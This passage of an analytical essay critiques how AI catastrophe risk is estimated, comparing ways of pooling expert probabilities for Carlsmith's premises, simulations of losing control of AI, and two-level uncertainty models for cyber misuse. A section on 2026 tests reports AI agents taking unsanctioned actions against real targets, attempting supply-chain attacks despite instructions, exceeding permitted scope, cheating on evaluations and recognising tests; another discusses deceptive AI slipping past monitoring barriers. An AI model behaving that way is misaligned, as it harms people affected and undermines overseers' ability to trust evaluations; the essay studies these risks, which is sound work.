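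The estimates from Carlsmith and the nine reviewers who gave a number for every premise show the same pattern. Multiplying each person's probabilities together and taking the arithmetic mean of the ten products gives 10.6%, while averaging the probabilities for each premise first and then multiplying those averages gives 5.6%.

Whether to mix people's answers depends on why the answers are correlated. If some people are optimistic or pessimistic by temperament, the correlation might reflect a bias that runs through each person's answers rather than a link between the premises. But if people disagree about something that affects several premises, such as how quickly AI abilities will grow, mixing their answers removes a real link between those premises. A simulation run may then combine one person's answer that assumes slow progress with another's that assumes fast progress.

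There is a further problem in the last row of the survey table. The geometric mean of respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk was 23.2%, but multiplying each respondent's premise probabilities together and then taking the geometric mean gives 2.3%. Bates thinks the answers are consistent because 23.2% is close to 18.7%, but the 18.7% comes from averaging each premise across people before multiplying. The tenfold gap could mean that long chains produce low estimates, as critics of Carlsmith's method argue. It could also come from routes to catastrophe outside the chain, or from a few respondents whose probabilities multiply to extremely small numbers.

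### What a "true risk" could be

Each draw in the simulation is a person's credence, not a property of the world. Bates nevertheless describes the distribution as showing how likely we are to live in worlds with different levels of risk. For half the worlds to have a risk below 3%, each world would need a true risk that people could be right or wrong about.

The probability that people are unsure about could be a physical chance. If a catastrophe depended on whether an atom decayed within an hour, the chance of decay would be a fact that someone could be unsure about. AI catastrophe doesn't obviously have a chance of this kind.

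A more useful definition of a world's risk is the probability that a well-informed person would give if they knew certain facts but not others. For example, they might know how hard alignment is but not how governments will respond. Each level of difficulty then defines a type of world, and the person's remaining uncertainty determines its risk.

On this definition, the distribution depends on which facts we fix. Carlsmith's estimate is about 5% if we fix none. If we fix whether his first three premises are true, there is a 79% chance of a world with no risk from this route and a 21% chance of a world with a 25% risk. If we fix everything that will ever happen, there is a 95% chance of a world with no risk and a 5% chance of a world with a 100% risk. All three descriptions express the same opinion. Anyone who puts the chance of a catastrophe below 50% also thinks, under the third description,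 that we probably live in a world with no risk.

The claim that we probably live in a world with a risk below 3% has no definite meaning until someone says which facts distinguish the worlds. Bates gave a good example of such a fact when a reader questioned his use of probabilities of probabilities. In his example, a house has a 50% chance of catching fire each year if a bad electrician called Smith wired it, and a 1% chance otherwise. An owner who thinks the overall risk is 10% should find out who did the wiring before choosing between replacing it and doing nothing.

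In this example, the two risks are frequencies that someone could check by counting fires in other houses, and the owner is unsure who did the wiring. The owner's distribution over the two risks is a probability of frequency in Kaplan and Garrick's sense. A similar distribution for AI would require a stated question, such as how hard alignment is, and each respondent's estimate of the risk under each possible answer.

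Bates's survey asked for only one number per premise. As with the epidemic forecasts, a single number can't show what kind of uncertainty the respondent had. If all 42 people had given identical answers, every run would have produced the same risk, however unsure they were. Bates notes that some respondents thought a high or a low probability was more plausible than one in between, but couldn't express this in the survey.

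The distribution therefore measures disagreement between people. It can describe possible worlds if we think one respondent's whole view is correct but don't know whose. In that case, each run of the simulation should use a single respondent's answers throughout.

Bates recommends that funders spend more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or low-risk world, and prepare a strategy for each. That makes sense if research could settle a fact that separates the two, as it could for the wiring, but disagreement alone doesn't show that such a fact exists. People may also control some of the relevant facts. One reader pointed out that alignment might be easy for well-funded developers and nearly impossible for everyone else, so the risk would depend on who can build AGI. Governments could then try to change which world we live in, as well as find out which one it is.

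### Why 25.5% is right for two possible chances

Suppose someone flips a fair coin to choose between two bags of 100 balls. One bag has 1 red ball and the other has 50, so the chance of drawing a red ball is either 1% or 50%. The arithmetic mean is 25.5%. The geometric mean of the odds 1/99 and 1 is about 0.1005, which corresponds to a probability of 9.1%.

The correct answer is 25.5%. If we repeated the procedure 1,000 times, we would expect about 500 draws from each bag, with 5 red balls from the first and 250 from the second, or 255 in total. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the ball is red. Someone who sold it for $9.13, the price based on the geometric mean, would lose more than $16 per ticket on average. The rule also fails if one bag has no red balls, because the geometric mean is then zero even though the other bag has 50.

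*Average probabilities, not log odds* recommends the arithmetic mean for a similar problem, in which one expert says 10%, another says 1%, and you don't know which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean is 3.2%. If exactly one expert has the right probability, and it is equally likely to be either, the problem is the same as choosing between the bags.

Anyone who treats Bates's runs as possible worlds must therefore use 9.65%. A reader who worked at the FTX Foundation but had no role in the contest made this objection, and added that 9.65% was probably too close to the fund's own view to win a prize. Another reader pointed out that 7.6% of the runs had a risk above 35%. If the runs are possible worlds, those alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points, which is more than 1.6%.

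Bates replied that he only weakly preferred the geometric mean and that there was a reasonable case for the arithmetic mean. He withdrew a footnote in which he had tried to connect the geometric mean to fair betting odds. In his view, any single average leaves out what matters, the shape of the distribution. The shape does matter for the house with uncertain wiring, where learning one fact would change the owner's plans. But the contest question was about a probability, and the shape makes no difference to a bet on one event.

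### When a geometric average makes sense

Forecasters who disagree may each have part of the evidence, so the best forecast may combine what they know instead of assuming that only one of them is right. Suppose an outsider says 10% and an insider with good information says either 0.1% or 0.01%. The arithmetic mean is about 5% in both cases, so it barely reflects how sure the insider is. The geometric mean of the odds gives 1.04% in the first case and 0.33% in the second.

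Geometric pooling has also done well in tests. Satopää and colleagues (2014) compared several rules on answers from about 1,300 forecasters to 69 questions about world politics, and the geometric mean of odds beat the arithmetic mean. In a later test on 847 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the average squared error was 0.116 for the geometric mean and 0.122 for the arithmetic mean. Part of the advantage may come from groups being underconfident, since the geometric rule tends to give more extreme answers. These tests are weak evidence about how well the rule works for a one-off catastrophe, because nobody can collect hundreds of resolved questions about it.

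Supporters also value geometric pooling because it gives the same answer whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose two forecasters, at 1% and 50%, agree that new evidence multiplies the odds by ten. If they update first, their probabilities become 9.2% and 90.9%, and the geometric pool is 50.1%. Pooling first and then multiplying the pooled odds by ten also gives 50.1%. With equal-weight arithmetic averaging, updating first gives 50.0%, but pooling first gives 77.4%.

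However, the arithmetic rule becomes consistent if we also update our trust in the forecasters. The evidence was about five times as likely on the second forecaster's view as on the first's. If we started with equal trust in both, the second should now get 83% of the weight, which makes the weighted average 77.4%. This reweighting makes sense if one of the forecasters has the right probability, because evidence about the event is then also evidence about which one is right. But if each has a different piece of information, it may be a mistake to reweight them as if they were rival theories.

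The geometric rule can also give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose one forecaster gives three election candidates 80%, 10% and 10%, and another gives them 10%, 80% and 10%. Pooling each candidate's odds separately gives 40%, 40% and 10%, which add up to only 90%. Pooling all three candidates together and rescaling brings the total to 100%, but each candidate's probability then depends on how many others we list.

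### Ord's objections to a default rule

Bates cited an earlier online post that recommended the geometric mean of odds as the default for combining forecasts. Ord, who co-wrote the Fermi paper, objected to this in the comments. His examples also apply to Bates's averages, though he wasn't responding to Bates.

In one example, you choose between a certain prize worth 10 and a gamble on a prize worth 500. One expert puts the probability of winning the gamble at 10% and another at 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.05%, which makes the gamble worth about 25, so you should take it. The geometric mean is 1%, which makes the gamble worth 5, so you should decline it. If the second expert lowered their estimate to one in a billion, geometric pooling would favor declining the gamble even if its prize were 1,000 times as large. Ord thought this was clearly wrong when the first expert might be right.

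Another of his examples counts against averaging probabilities at all. Suppose an institution has either a 10% or a 0.1% chance of failing each year, so its expected lifespan is either 10 or 1,000 years. If the two are equally likely, the overall expected lifespan is 505 years. The arithmetic mean of the yearly chances, 5.05%, would give about 20 years, and the geometric pool would give about 100. The correct method is to calculate the result under each probability and then average the results. For a single event, this is the same as taking the arithmetic mean of the probabilities.

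Ord also described a game in which three players, A, B and C, each get one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. A and B each look at their own card and privately tell you that C has a 50% chance of winning. You can then conclude that neither has the king, so C is certain to win, even though any average of their estimates is 50%. The right way to combine opinions depends on what each person knows and how their information overlaps.

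The person who proposed the default accepted that the arithmetic mean is right when experts reason from mutually exclusive assumptions. He still favoured the geometric mean, though less confidently, for forecasters who had already considered each other's arguments.

That defence would apply best to respondents' final judgements. In Bates's survey, pooling the direct answers about overall risk with the geometric rule gives 23.2%. The 1.6% comes from pooling thousands of simulated products that mix different people's answers, so the products don't represent a set of forecasters or a set of possible worlds. I can't find an interpretation of them that makes 1.6% the right probability.

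The 1.6% figure is also sensitive to a few extreme answers. When Bates later removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each premise, at a reader's suggestion, the geometric mean rose to about 7%. The estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers show a similar effect. Including Thorstad's product of about one in five million lowers the geometric mean of the ten estimates from about 5% to 1.5%, but lowers the arithmetic mean only from 11.8% to 10.6%. How far to trust the geometric mean therefore depends heavily on whether one person's very low estimate reflects strong evidence or just a few confident guesses.

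### Uncertainty about the chain itself

The simulation assumes that catastrophe requires all six premises to be true. Some readers objected that this biases the estimate downwards, because it leaves out other routes to the same outcome. One of them proposed collecting several models of AI risk, estimating how plausible each is, and averaging their results. He thought this would give a substantially higher estimate, and that the 1.6% headline was therefore misleading.

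Even modest doubt about the model's structure could largely determine such an average. Suppose someone thinks the risk is 1.6% if the six-premise model is right, but has 20% credence in a model with more routes to catastrophe and a 50% risk. Their overall estimate is 0.8 × 1.6% + 0.2 × 50%, or 11.3%, and almost nine-tenths of it comes from the model they think is probably wrong. The 50% is only an illustration, and an equally plausible alternative model might give a lower risk than Bates's.

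Bates agreed that uncertainty about the structure was important but said it needed a separate essay. He had tried merging some of the premises, which made very low-risk results less common but hardly changed the geometric mean. Merging premises shortens the chain but does not add another route to catastrophe.

He also disputed that a better structure would necessarily raise the estimate. He agreed that the chance of AI causing some disaster was well above 1.6%, but the contest question covered only AGI escaping human control. In a model with more routes, people might deliberately misuse AI first, which could make such an escape less likely. He narrowed the wording of his claims to reflect this and later published a model in which a catastrophe and a solution to alignment can occur in either order.

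## Simulations of losing control of AI: one unknown fact or many chances

Carlsmith estimates a single probability of catastrophe by 2070, so he doesn't have to specify how many AI systems there will be. But anyone who simulates people losing control of AI has to decide which events happen once in each simulated world and which happen many times.

Four published simulations handle this differently. Bates's later model simulates when a catastrophe and a solution to alignment would happen. Another team built an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument in Analytica, a commercial modelling program. Gomez, in *A Monte Carlo Simulation for estimating the risk of loss of control*, weighs AI capabilities against safeguards. A preprint from June 2026 uses bow-tie analysis, a method from industrial safety. None has gone through peer review in its published form.

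### Fifty systems

Suppose developers deploy fifty advanced AI systems, and each has a 10% probability of being dangerously misaligned. If the systems are independent, the chance that at least one is misaligned is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. The 10% could instead be our probability that the training method they all share doesn't work. Then either all fifty are misaligned or none are, and the chance of at least one is 10%. The expected number of misaligned systems is five in both cases.

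The risk may depend partly on one unknown fact and partly on separate chances for each system. Suppose someone has 5% credence that the shared method fails completely. Each system's overall probability of being misaligned stays at 10% if that probability is 5.3% when the method works, since 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 = 0.10. The chance of at least one misaligned system is then 93.6%.

If one misaligned system is enough for a catastrophe, safety requires all fifty to behave. Redrawing a shared fact for each system then overstates the risk. The error runs the other way when only one safeguard has to hold. Suppose a developer has five safeguards that each have a 10% probability of failing, and loses control only if they all fail:

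| How failures are related | At least one of 50 systems is misaligned | All 5 safeguards fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 99.5% | 0.001% |
| 5% credence in a shared flaw, otherwise independent | 93.6% | 5.0% |
| Entirely shared | 10% | 10% |

A 5% credence in a shared flaw hardly changes the result for the fifty systems but makes the failure of all five safeguards 5,000 times as likely.

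Some catastrophes might require several misaligned systems to act together. If eight of the fifty were needed, the risk would still be higher with independent draws (12%) than with a shared flaw (10%). If nine were needed, independent draws would give a 6% risk, and the shared flaw would be more dangerous.

The two meanings of 10% also lead to different estimates after one system turns out to be misaligned. The probability that the next system is misaligned stays at 10% if the systems are independent, rises to 100% if they share the flaw, and rises to 53% in the mixed case.

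### What each simulation draws

| Simulation | Type of publication | How often it draws alignment difficulty or safeguard strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bates's later model | Contest essay | One date for solving alignment per simulated world |
| Analytica version of Carlsmith | Online article with interactive model | Once per simulated world, if the user adds a spread |
| Gomez | Course project | Once per run, for one deployed AI model |
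| Bow-tie preprint | Preprint | Separately for each cause, so up to three times per simulated world |

### Bates's race between catastrophe and alignment

Bates's later model, which he entered in an Open Philanthropy contest, simulates which of three outcomes happens first: a catastrophe caused by AI outside human control, a complete solution to alignment, or an unrelated catastrophe such as a nuclear war. The AI catastrophe happens only after a series of steps based on Carlsmith's premises. The model simulates thousands of worlds, drawing dates for each from a survey that Bates ran in 2022. This lowers the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe from 9.8% to 6.7%. Part of that reduction comes from worlds where an unrelated catastrophe happens first, so the total risk of catastrophe falls by less.

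About 20% of respondents expected alignment to be solved before an AI catastrophe, but the median dates were 2054–2057 for a catastrophe and 2060 for a solution. In a model that used only the medians, the solution would always come too late. Drawing dates at random lets it come first in some runs.

Drawing one date per world makes sense for a problem that people solve only once. But Bates keeps the probabilities of Carlsmith's steps the same whatever the date, even though a very hard alignment problem would make developers both more likely to deploy misaligned AI and likely to take longer to find a solution.

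Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be hard or manageable. If it is hard, there is an 80% chance that developers deploy AI that would cause a catastrophe without a timely solution, and an 80% chance that the solution comes too late. If it is manageable, both chances are 20%. A simulation that draws the two events independently, each at its average chance of 50%, gives a 25% risk of catastrophe. A simulation that first draws whether alignment is hard, then uses that result for both events, gives the average of 64% and 4%, or 34%. In the second simulation, timely solutions prevent about a third of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur, rather than half.

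Bates also finds that inventing AI in 2070 instead of 2024 roughly halves the risk, although he isn't confident that his model can support conclusions about delay. The result depends on how far extra time raises the chance of solving alignment. If researchers have an independent 5% chance of solving it each year, they have a 91% chance of solving it within 46 years. But someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that no complete solution exists can't put the chance of finding one above 50%, however long the delay. Bates allows for the possibility that no solution exists only in worlds based on respondents who gave no date for alignment.

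### Carlsmith's argument in Analytica

Users of the Analytica model enter probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises, or choose his reviewers' estimates, and the program multiplies them. Users can also add a spread around each probability, based on how much the reviewers disagreed, and the program then draws one value per premise in each run. The model doesn't represent individual AI systems or years, so it can't redraw the difficulty of alignment for each system or year within a run.

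It does draw each premise's probability separately, so it mixes optimists' answers with pessimists', as Bates's first simulation did. The modellers infer from one of their curves that about 10% of experts would put the risk above 17%. Yet of the nine reviewers who gave a number for every premise, two gave numbers whose product was above 17% (30% and 44%). Nine people are too few to measure expert opinion, but mixing answers in this way would lower the share above 17%.

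Adding a wide spread around Carlsmith's own numbers lowers the median risk from 5% to about 0.75% but barely changes the mean. The modellers explain that this fall in risk is an illusion. If the argument instead listed six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, a wider spread would raise the median risk.

The model also includes rougher outside estimates, based on questions such as how often past predictions of catastrophe came true, and users choose how much weight to give them. If Carlsmith's chain gives 5% and the outside estimates give 1%, weighting the chain three times as heavily gives 4%. Participants in a workshop on the model recommended equal weights, which would give 3%. These weights are credences about which kind of reasoning to trust, so anyone extending the model to many AI systems or years should use one kind of reasoning throughout each simulated world, rather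 than choosing again for every system.

The workshop participants took Carlsmith's premise about the difficulty of alignment to mean that at least one advanced system is misaligned and that any given system has a reasonable chance of being misaligned. They pointed out that aligned systems might also exist and might help with defence. In the example of fifty systems, 45 are aligned on average if failures are independent, but none are if the shared training method fails. The chance that humanity could stop a misaligned system may therefore depend on why it is misaligned.

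### Gomez's capabilities and safeguards

Gomez built her simulation in 2024 as a four-week project for a course on AI alignment. Each run draws a value for every dangerous capability and every safeguard, weights the values by importance, and totals the capabilities and safeguards separately. An S-shaped curve then converts the difference between the two totals into a probability of losing control.

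With the AI capabilities of the time, the median of 10,000 runs was about 1 in 60 million. When Gomez raised the capabilities and left the safeguards unchanged, the median rose to 14.5%, with individual runs ranging from 1.2% to 81%.

The very low first figure depends heavily on how steep Gomez made the curve. If the curve were half as steep, the median would be about 1 in 7,800, with the same capabilities and safeguards. Gomez compares her results with maximum accident probabilities for nuclear reactors and aircraft. Engineers can check those probabilities against years of operation, but there is no similar record for checking her curve.

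The model's probabilities describe a single deployment, so drawing each safeguard's strength once is reasonable. The model doesn't specify how to treat later deployments. If a company deploys ten AI models behind the same safeguards, the 14.5% could be the chance that the safeguards fail for all ten. If each AI model instead has an independent 14.5% chance, the probability of losing control at least once is 79%.

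Gomez acknowledges that she chose the safeguard values and all the weights herself. She also says that the model doesn't match particular capabilities with the safeguards meant to contain them, and suggests a Bayesian network as one way to match them.

### The bow-tie preprint

A bow-tie diagram shows an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers on the left might prevent the event, and those on the right might limit the damage. In the preprint, the event is the loss of human control over advanced AI by 2070.

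The simulation includes six causes of losing control of AI, with central probabilities between 10% and 20%. It multiplies each probability by the failure probabilities of two or three barriers. For deceptive AI, the barriers are training it to accept correction, monitoring it, and general alignment techniques, so the risk from this cause is 20% × 60% × 50% × 45%, or 2.7%. Adding up all six causes in 1,000 simulated worlds gives a median risk of 12.8%, with a 90% range from 11.3% to 14.4%.

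Alignment techniques are a barrier against three of the six causes, but the preprint lists them as three separate barriers and describes independent draws for each. The same techniques could therefore be strong against one cause and weak against another in a single simulated world.

The range is narrow mostly because the draws are independent, so their high and low values tend to cancel out, but the preprint presents the narrowness as a sign of robustness. When its sensitivity test moves the probabilities of all six causes together, the risk ranges from 8.2% to 17.9%, a span three times as wide as the 90% range. The formula gives 4% if every input, including the barriers, is at the favourable end of its range, and 30% if every input is at the unfavourable end. A single unknown that affects most of the inputs, such as how good AI becomes at deceiving people, could put the true risk well outside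 the published range.

Some of the failure probabilities also come from credences about one-off facts. The preprint calls them probabilities of "failure on demand", an engineering term for how often a safety device fails when needed. But it bases its 45% probability that alignment techniques fail partly on Carlsmith's 40% credence that alignment is much harder than misalignment. It cites the same credence for the probability of deceptive AI and for the probability that training AI to accept correction fails, then multiplies the three probabilities.

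Multiplying average probabilities can greatly understate the risk. Suppose there is a 40% chance that alignment is hard. If it is, deceptive AI has a 50% chance of appearing, and each of the two barriers has a 90% chance of failing. If it isn't, deceptive AI never appears, and the barriers have 40% and 15% chances of failing. The averages match the preprint's 20%, 60% and 45%, whose product is 5.4%. But the correct probability that deceptive AI appears and both barriers fail is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 16.2%, which is three times as high.

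In the preprint's model, the three barriers against deceptive AI are tested at most once before 2070, and the probability that all three fail is 13.5%. If deceptive systems made ten attempts, each with an independent 13.5% chance of getting past the barriers, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 77%. If the barriers either always worked or never did, that probability would stay at 13.5%.

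The preprint also reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10 if people lose control, and concludes that barriers against the consequences are effective. But its formula multiplies severity by the 12.8% chance of losing control. With the preprint's central values, the six consequences have a combined severity of about 14 once control is lost, and 12.8% of that is 1.8. The score is therefore low mostly because the model makes losing control unlikely.

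### Test runs in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, now has data on how often some kinds of misbehaviour occur. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs (8%).

That average doesn't describe any of the seven models in the exercise. Nine of the ten runs with misbehavior involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which misbehaved in 21% of its runs. The other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which misbehaved in 3% of its runs, and the remaining five models didn't misbehave in any.

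The runs were not independent either. Some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind, and a mistake in some prompts led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. A standard 95% interval for 10 out of 122 is 4.5% to 14.4%, but it assumes independent runs, so it understates the uncertainty.

A much larger review found a far lower rate. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 of its own runs, or about one in 47,000. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, but Anthropic's models reached the internet only because of a configuration error, so Anthropic's rate partly measures how often testers make such errors.

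Even the ranking of two models can depend on the test. AISI later ran simulations of supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether models exceed their permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible, and Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives figures from OpenAI's simulation of ordinary internal tasks:

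| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI: completed a simulated supply-chain attack | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs |
| OpenAI: exceeded permitted scope on a difficult or impossible task | 48% of cases | 0% of cases |
| OpenAI: serious flags in simulated internal work | 0.13 per 100 tasks | 0.06 per 100 tasks |

Each figure is a frequency for one model, one set of tasks and one definition of misbehaviour. AISI had also switched off filters that normally block cyberattacks. None of the rows gives the probability that Astra is misaligned.

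Within one test, a model's tendency to misbehave stays the same while its behaviour varies from run to run. For example, Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of AISI's cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* finds no clear link between cheating and capability, and suggests that training methods strongly affect cheating. Fifty systems trained in the same way may therefore share a tendency to misbehave, even if they don't all misbehave on the same task.

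### From test runs to deployment

Applying a misbehaviour rate from tests to ordinary use requires a credence that AI models behave similarly in both. Models may recognise that they are being tested, and Help Net Security says AISI considers this the main limitation of its supply-chain results. Transformer reports that Apollo Research's independent evaluation of Astra found so many signs of this awareness that Apollo considered low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence about the model's alignment.

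Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that Sol's 6.3% attack rate in testing also applies to some kind of everyday work, and an 80% chance that safeguards prevent such attacks completely. The average chance of an attack per task is then 1.3%. Over 100 tasks, the chance of at least one attack is about 20%, because the rate is either 6.3% for every task or zero for every task. A simulation that applied this average independently to each task would give 72%.

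The credence also has to cover changes in the models. OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved AISI's hardest hacking test in all 12 attempts, while Sol never solved it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Since AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, a modeller can't infer from a successor's greater skill whether it will misbehave more or less often.

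The test results can settle the modest claim that some AI systems take harmful actions nobody asked for. They can't directly supply a value for Carlsmith's premise that alignment is much harder than misalignment, but they can change someone's credence in it. If someone shared Carlsmith's 40% credence and thought incidents like these were 95% likely by 2026 if the premise is true and 60% likely if it is false, their credence should now be 51%. Carlsmith's next premise requires more than $1 trillion in damage, and AISI found no evidence that its incident had caused any real-world harm.

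## Calculating the two kinds of uncertainty separately

A two-level simulation can use both credences and frequencies, such as how often an AI model misbehaves in tests, without confusing them. It has an outer loop for unknown facts and an inner loop for chance events.

### One possible world at a time

The simulation has five steps:

1. The computer draws one value for each unknown fact, such as how often attacks succeed on average. Together, these values describe one possible world.
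2. It simulates a year of attacks in that world. It draws how many attacks there are, who makes them, which ones succeed and what each success costs, then adds up the losses.
3. It simulates thousands more years without changing the facts. The share of years that reach each level of loss gives that world's loss curve.
4. It draws a new set of facts and repeats the process, perhaps 1,000 times.
5. The modeller reports all the curves, or a summary such as their average and a range that covers 90% of them.

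An example with only four possible worlds is small enough to calculate exactly. Suppose we have 30% credence that AI's benchmark skills carry over to real attacks. If they do, 10% of attacks succeed on average, and if they don't, 2% do. The long-run average number of attacks is either 20 or 60 a year. We give the higher figure 60% credence if skills carry over and 20% if they don't, because a method that works attracts more attackers. Each attack comes from a different attacker, and attacks are independent of one another within each possible world. One success in ten costs $1 billion, and the others cost $10 million each.

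| Possible world | Credence | Expected yearly loss | Chance of losing $1 billion or more in a year | Chance of losing $2 billion or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skills don't carry over, 20 attacks a year | 56% | $44 million | 3.9% | 0.08% |
| Skills don't carry over, 60 attacks a year | 14% | $131 million | 11.3% | 0.7% |
| Skills carry over, 20 attacks a year | 12% | $218 million | 18.1% | 1.8% |
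| Skills carry over, 60 attacks a year | 18% | $654 million | 45.1% | 12.2% |
| Average, weighted by credence | | $187 million | 14.1% | 2.5% |

The percentages in the last two columns represent chance, and the differences between the four worlds represent a lack of knowledge. Finding out whether benchmark skills carry over would rule out two of the worlds.

The inner loop needs enough simulated years to keep random scatter in its results small. If the true chance of a large loss is 1% a year, most runs of 1,000 years will give estimates between 0.4% and 1.6%, and a reader could mistake that scatter for ignorance about the world. With 100,000 years, most estimates fall between 0.94% and 1.06%.

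A modeller who wants only the average curve for next year can save time by simulating one year in each world. But the modeller can't extend that average to longer periods, because the unknown facts stay the same from year to year.

### Sorting the inputs of a cyber model

Most inputs of a cyber misuse model have a part in each loop:

| Input | Outer loop | Inner loop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts | Long-run average number of attacks a year | Number of attacks this year |
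| Attackers | Average skill, and how widely skill varies | Each attacker's skill, kept for all their attempts |
| Success | Average success rate for each step | Whether each step of an attack succeeds |
| AI assistance | How well benchmark skills carry over | Whether the AI's help is right in a given attack |
| Losses | Average loss, and how common very large losses are | Loss from each successful attack |

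Some inputs, such as a leaked exploit, are harder to place because they affect many attacks at once. A leak like the one behind both WannaCry and NotPetya can make many attacks in the same year more likely to succeed. This input can change from year to year, so it belongs in the inner loop, but the computer should draw it once per year and apply it to every attack in that year.

Learning and adaptation don't fit either loop well, because they change gradually in response to earlier attacks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed problems like this one. It describes most current risk models as snapshots, with a likely attack path and an assumed level of defence. Modellers could add rules for how defenders and attackers respond to each other, but this would require many more inputs and increase the uncertainty.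 Alternatively, they could keep the model simple and update it often.

Ignoring change over time can have a large effect on risk estimates. *Two-Dimensional Monte Carlo Simulation and Beyond* (Simon, 1999) applied four methods to data from one polluted site in the United States. The estimates of high-end risk ranged from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 300. The lowest came from a method that let the pollutant's concentration change over time. Two of the other three methods were two-level simulations, so separating the loops doesn't remove the need to model change over time.

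Whether an uncertainty counts as random or epistemic can also depend on the model. For example, a panel of the National Academies notes that analysts can treat earthquakes in the eastern United States as random events with an average rate, or model individual faults whose number, location and stress are mostly unknown. The second model has much more epistemic uncertainty, but the panel says the total uncertainty and the average hazard curve would be about the same. Similarly, a modeller can treat a state's cyberattacks as random events or as the result of plans that a spy could discover. So a modeller whose curves are more widely spread than another's doesn't necessarily know less.

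### Asking experts for the rate, then the spread

A two-level simulation needs separate estimates of averages and of how much attacks differ. SaferAI already asks clearly about averages. Murray and colleagues prompt simulated experts for a 90% range that shows confidence in the estimate, "not reflecting variance within a population".

To check whether a human expert has understood that the range should be for the average, an interviewer can ask how much it would shrink if the expert could see the records of 10,000 similar attacks. A range for the average should shrink to almost nothing. If the expert says it would stay wide because some groups are much better than others, they have described the spread between attackers instead.

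The modeller should next ask experts about that spread while holding the average fixed. For example, the modeller can ask how often the best tenth of groups would succeed if the average success rate were exactly 10%. An answer of 55% implies that the other groups average 5%. Fixing the average keeps experts from including their doubt about it in both answers. For losses, the modeller can ask what a typical successful attack costs and what the worst one in a hundred costs.

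Finally, the modeller should ask the expert which facts would change several of their answers at once. An expert might say that all their estimates for AI-assisted steps depend on whether the skills AI shows on benchmarks carry over to real tasks. The modeller then asks how likely the expert thinks this is, and what each average would be if it is true and if it is false.

Asking about one shared fact is easier than asking how every pair of inputs is related. Jackson and colleagues point out that five inputs have ten pairs and ten inputs have 45. With one shared fact, an expert can cover ten inputs with 21 numbers: two averages for each input and one credence. The modeller can also check the answers for consistency. An expert who gives success rates of 2% and 10%, with 30% credence in the higher one, should have given an overall average of 4.4%. If they said 8% earlier, the modeller can ask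 them to reconsider.

### Paté-Cornell's six levels

Paté-Cornell (1996), in *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, describes six levels of detail in the treatment of uncertainty. In SaferAI's companion paper, Touzet and colleagues summarise the levels and say that aiming for the higher ones is critical for high-stakes decisions about AI. The last column below shows where the published misuse models fit:

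| Level | What the analyst reports | Published misuse models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A hazard exists | None |
| 1 | The worst possible harm | None |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound on harm for the people most likely to be affected | None |
| 3 | A single best estimate, such as a mean or median | SaferAI's cyber models, MOCET, GovAI's expected deaths and damage |
| 4 | One curve showing the probability of reaching each level of harm | FRI's epidemic forecasts, GovAI's worm survey and the phishing network, all in part |
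| 5 | A family of curves | GovAI's bioterrorism model, at one level of harm |

SaferAI's models are at Level 3 even though they produce a distribution, because it covers only the expected loss.

FRI's question about 2028 gives the probability of more than 100,000 deaths, which is one point on a Level 4 curve. GovAI's worm survey gives a few points, such as the probability of a worm that causes $10 billion in damage. The phishing network would give probabilities for broad categories of risk, such as "High" and "Intolerable".

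Righetti's bioterrorism model comes closest to Level 5, because it gives the yearly probability of an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths and a range around that probability. However, it doesn't give a full set of curves for larger death tolls, and its range for expected deaths combines ignorance with chance.

Touzet and colleagues say that the distance between the curves at Level 5 represents the spread among data sources, such as expert opinions. This spread leaves out any uncertainty that all the experts share, so the outer loop should include each expert's own uncertainty as well as the disagreement between experts.

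Level 1 is enough if the worst possible harm is tolerable. Paté-Cornell notes that a detailed treatment can be complex and costly, and discusses when a full two-level analysis is justified.

### Disagreement about the model itself

Experts can also disagree about which steps and links a model should include. Jackson and colleagues say that both the structure of catastrophic AI scenarios and the values of important inputs are contested. Existing work usually conveys this uncertainty by describing several scenarios without giving probabilities. Their paper compares SaferAI's method with the Bayesian networks from Berkeley, and their team includes developers of each.

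Workshop participants were beginning to agree that the field needs several models. If models with different assumptions give similar results, confidence in those results increases. If the results differ, comparing them shows which assumptions matter most. Models may also rank the same defence as best while giving very different estimates of yearly damage, and Jackson and colleagues think this consistency may matter more for decisions than absolute accuracy.

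But agreement between models is strong evidence only if the models are independent. Righetti wrote GovAI's bioterrorism report and also worked on FRI's first epidemic forecasts, so similar results from the two would be weaker evidence than similar results from separate teams. Models can also produce similar results because they all leave out the same thing.

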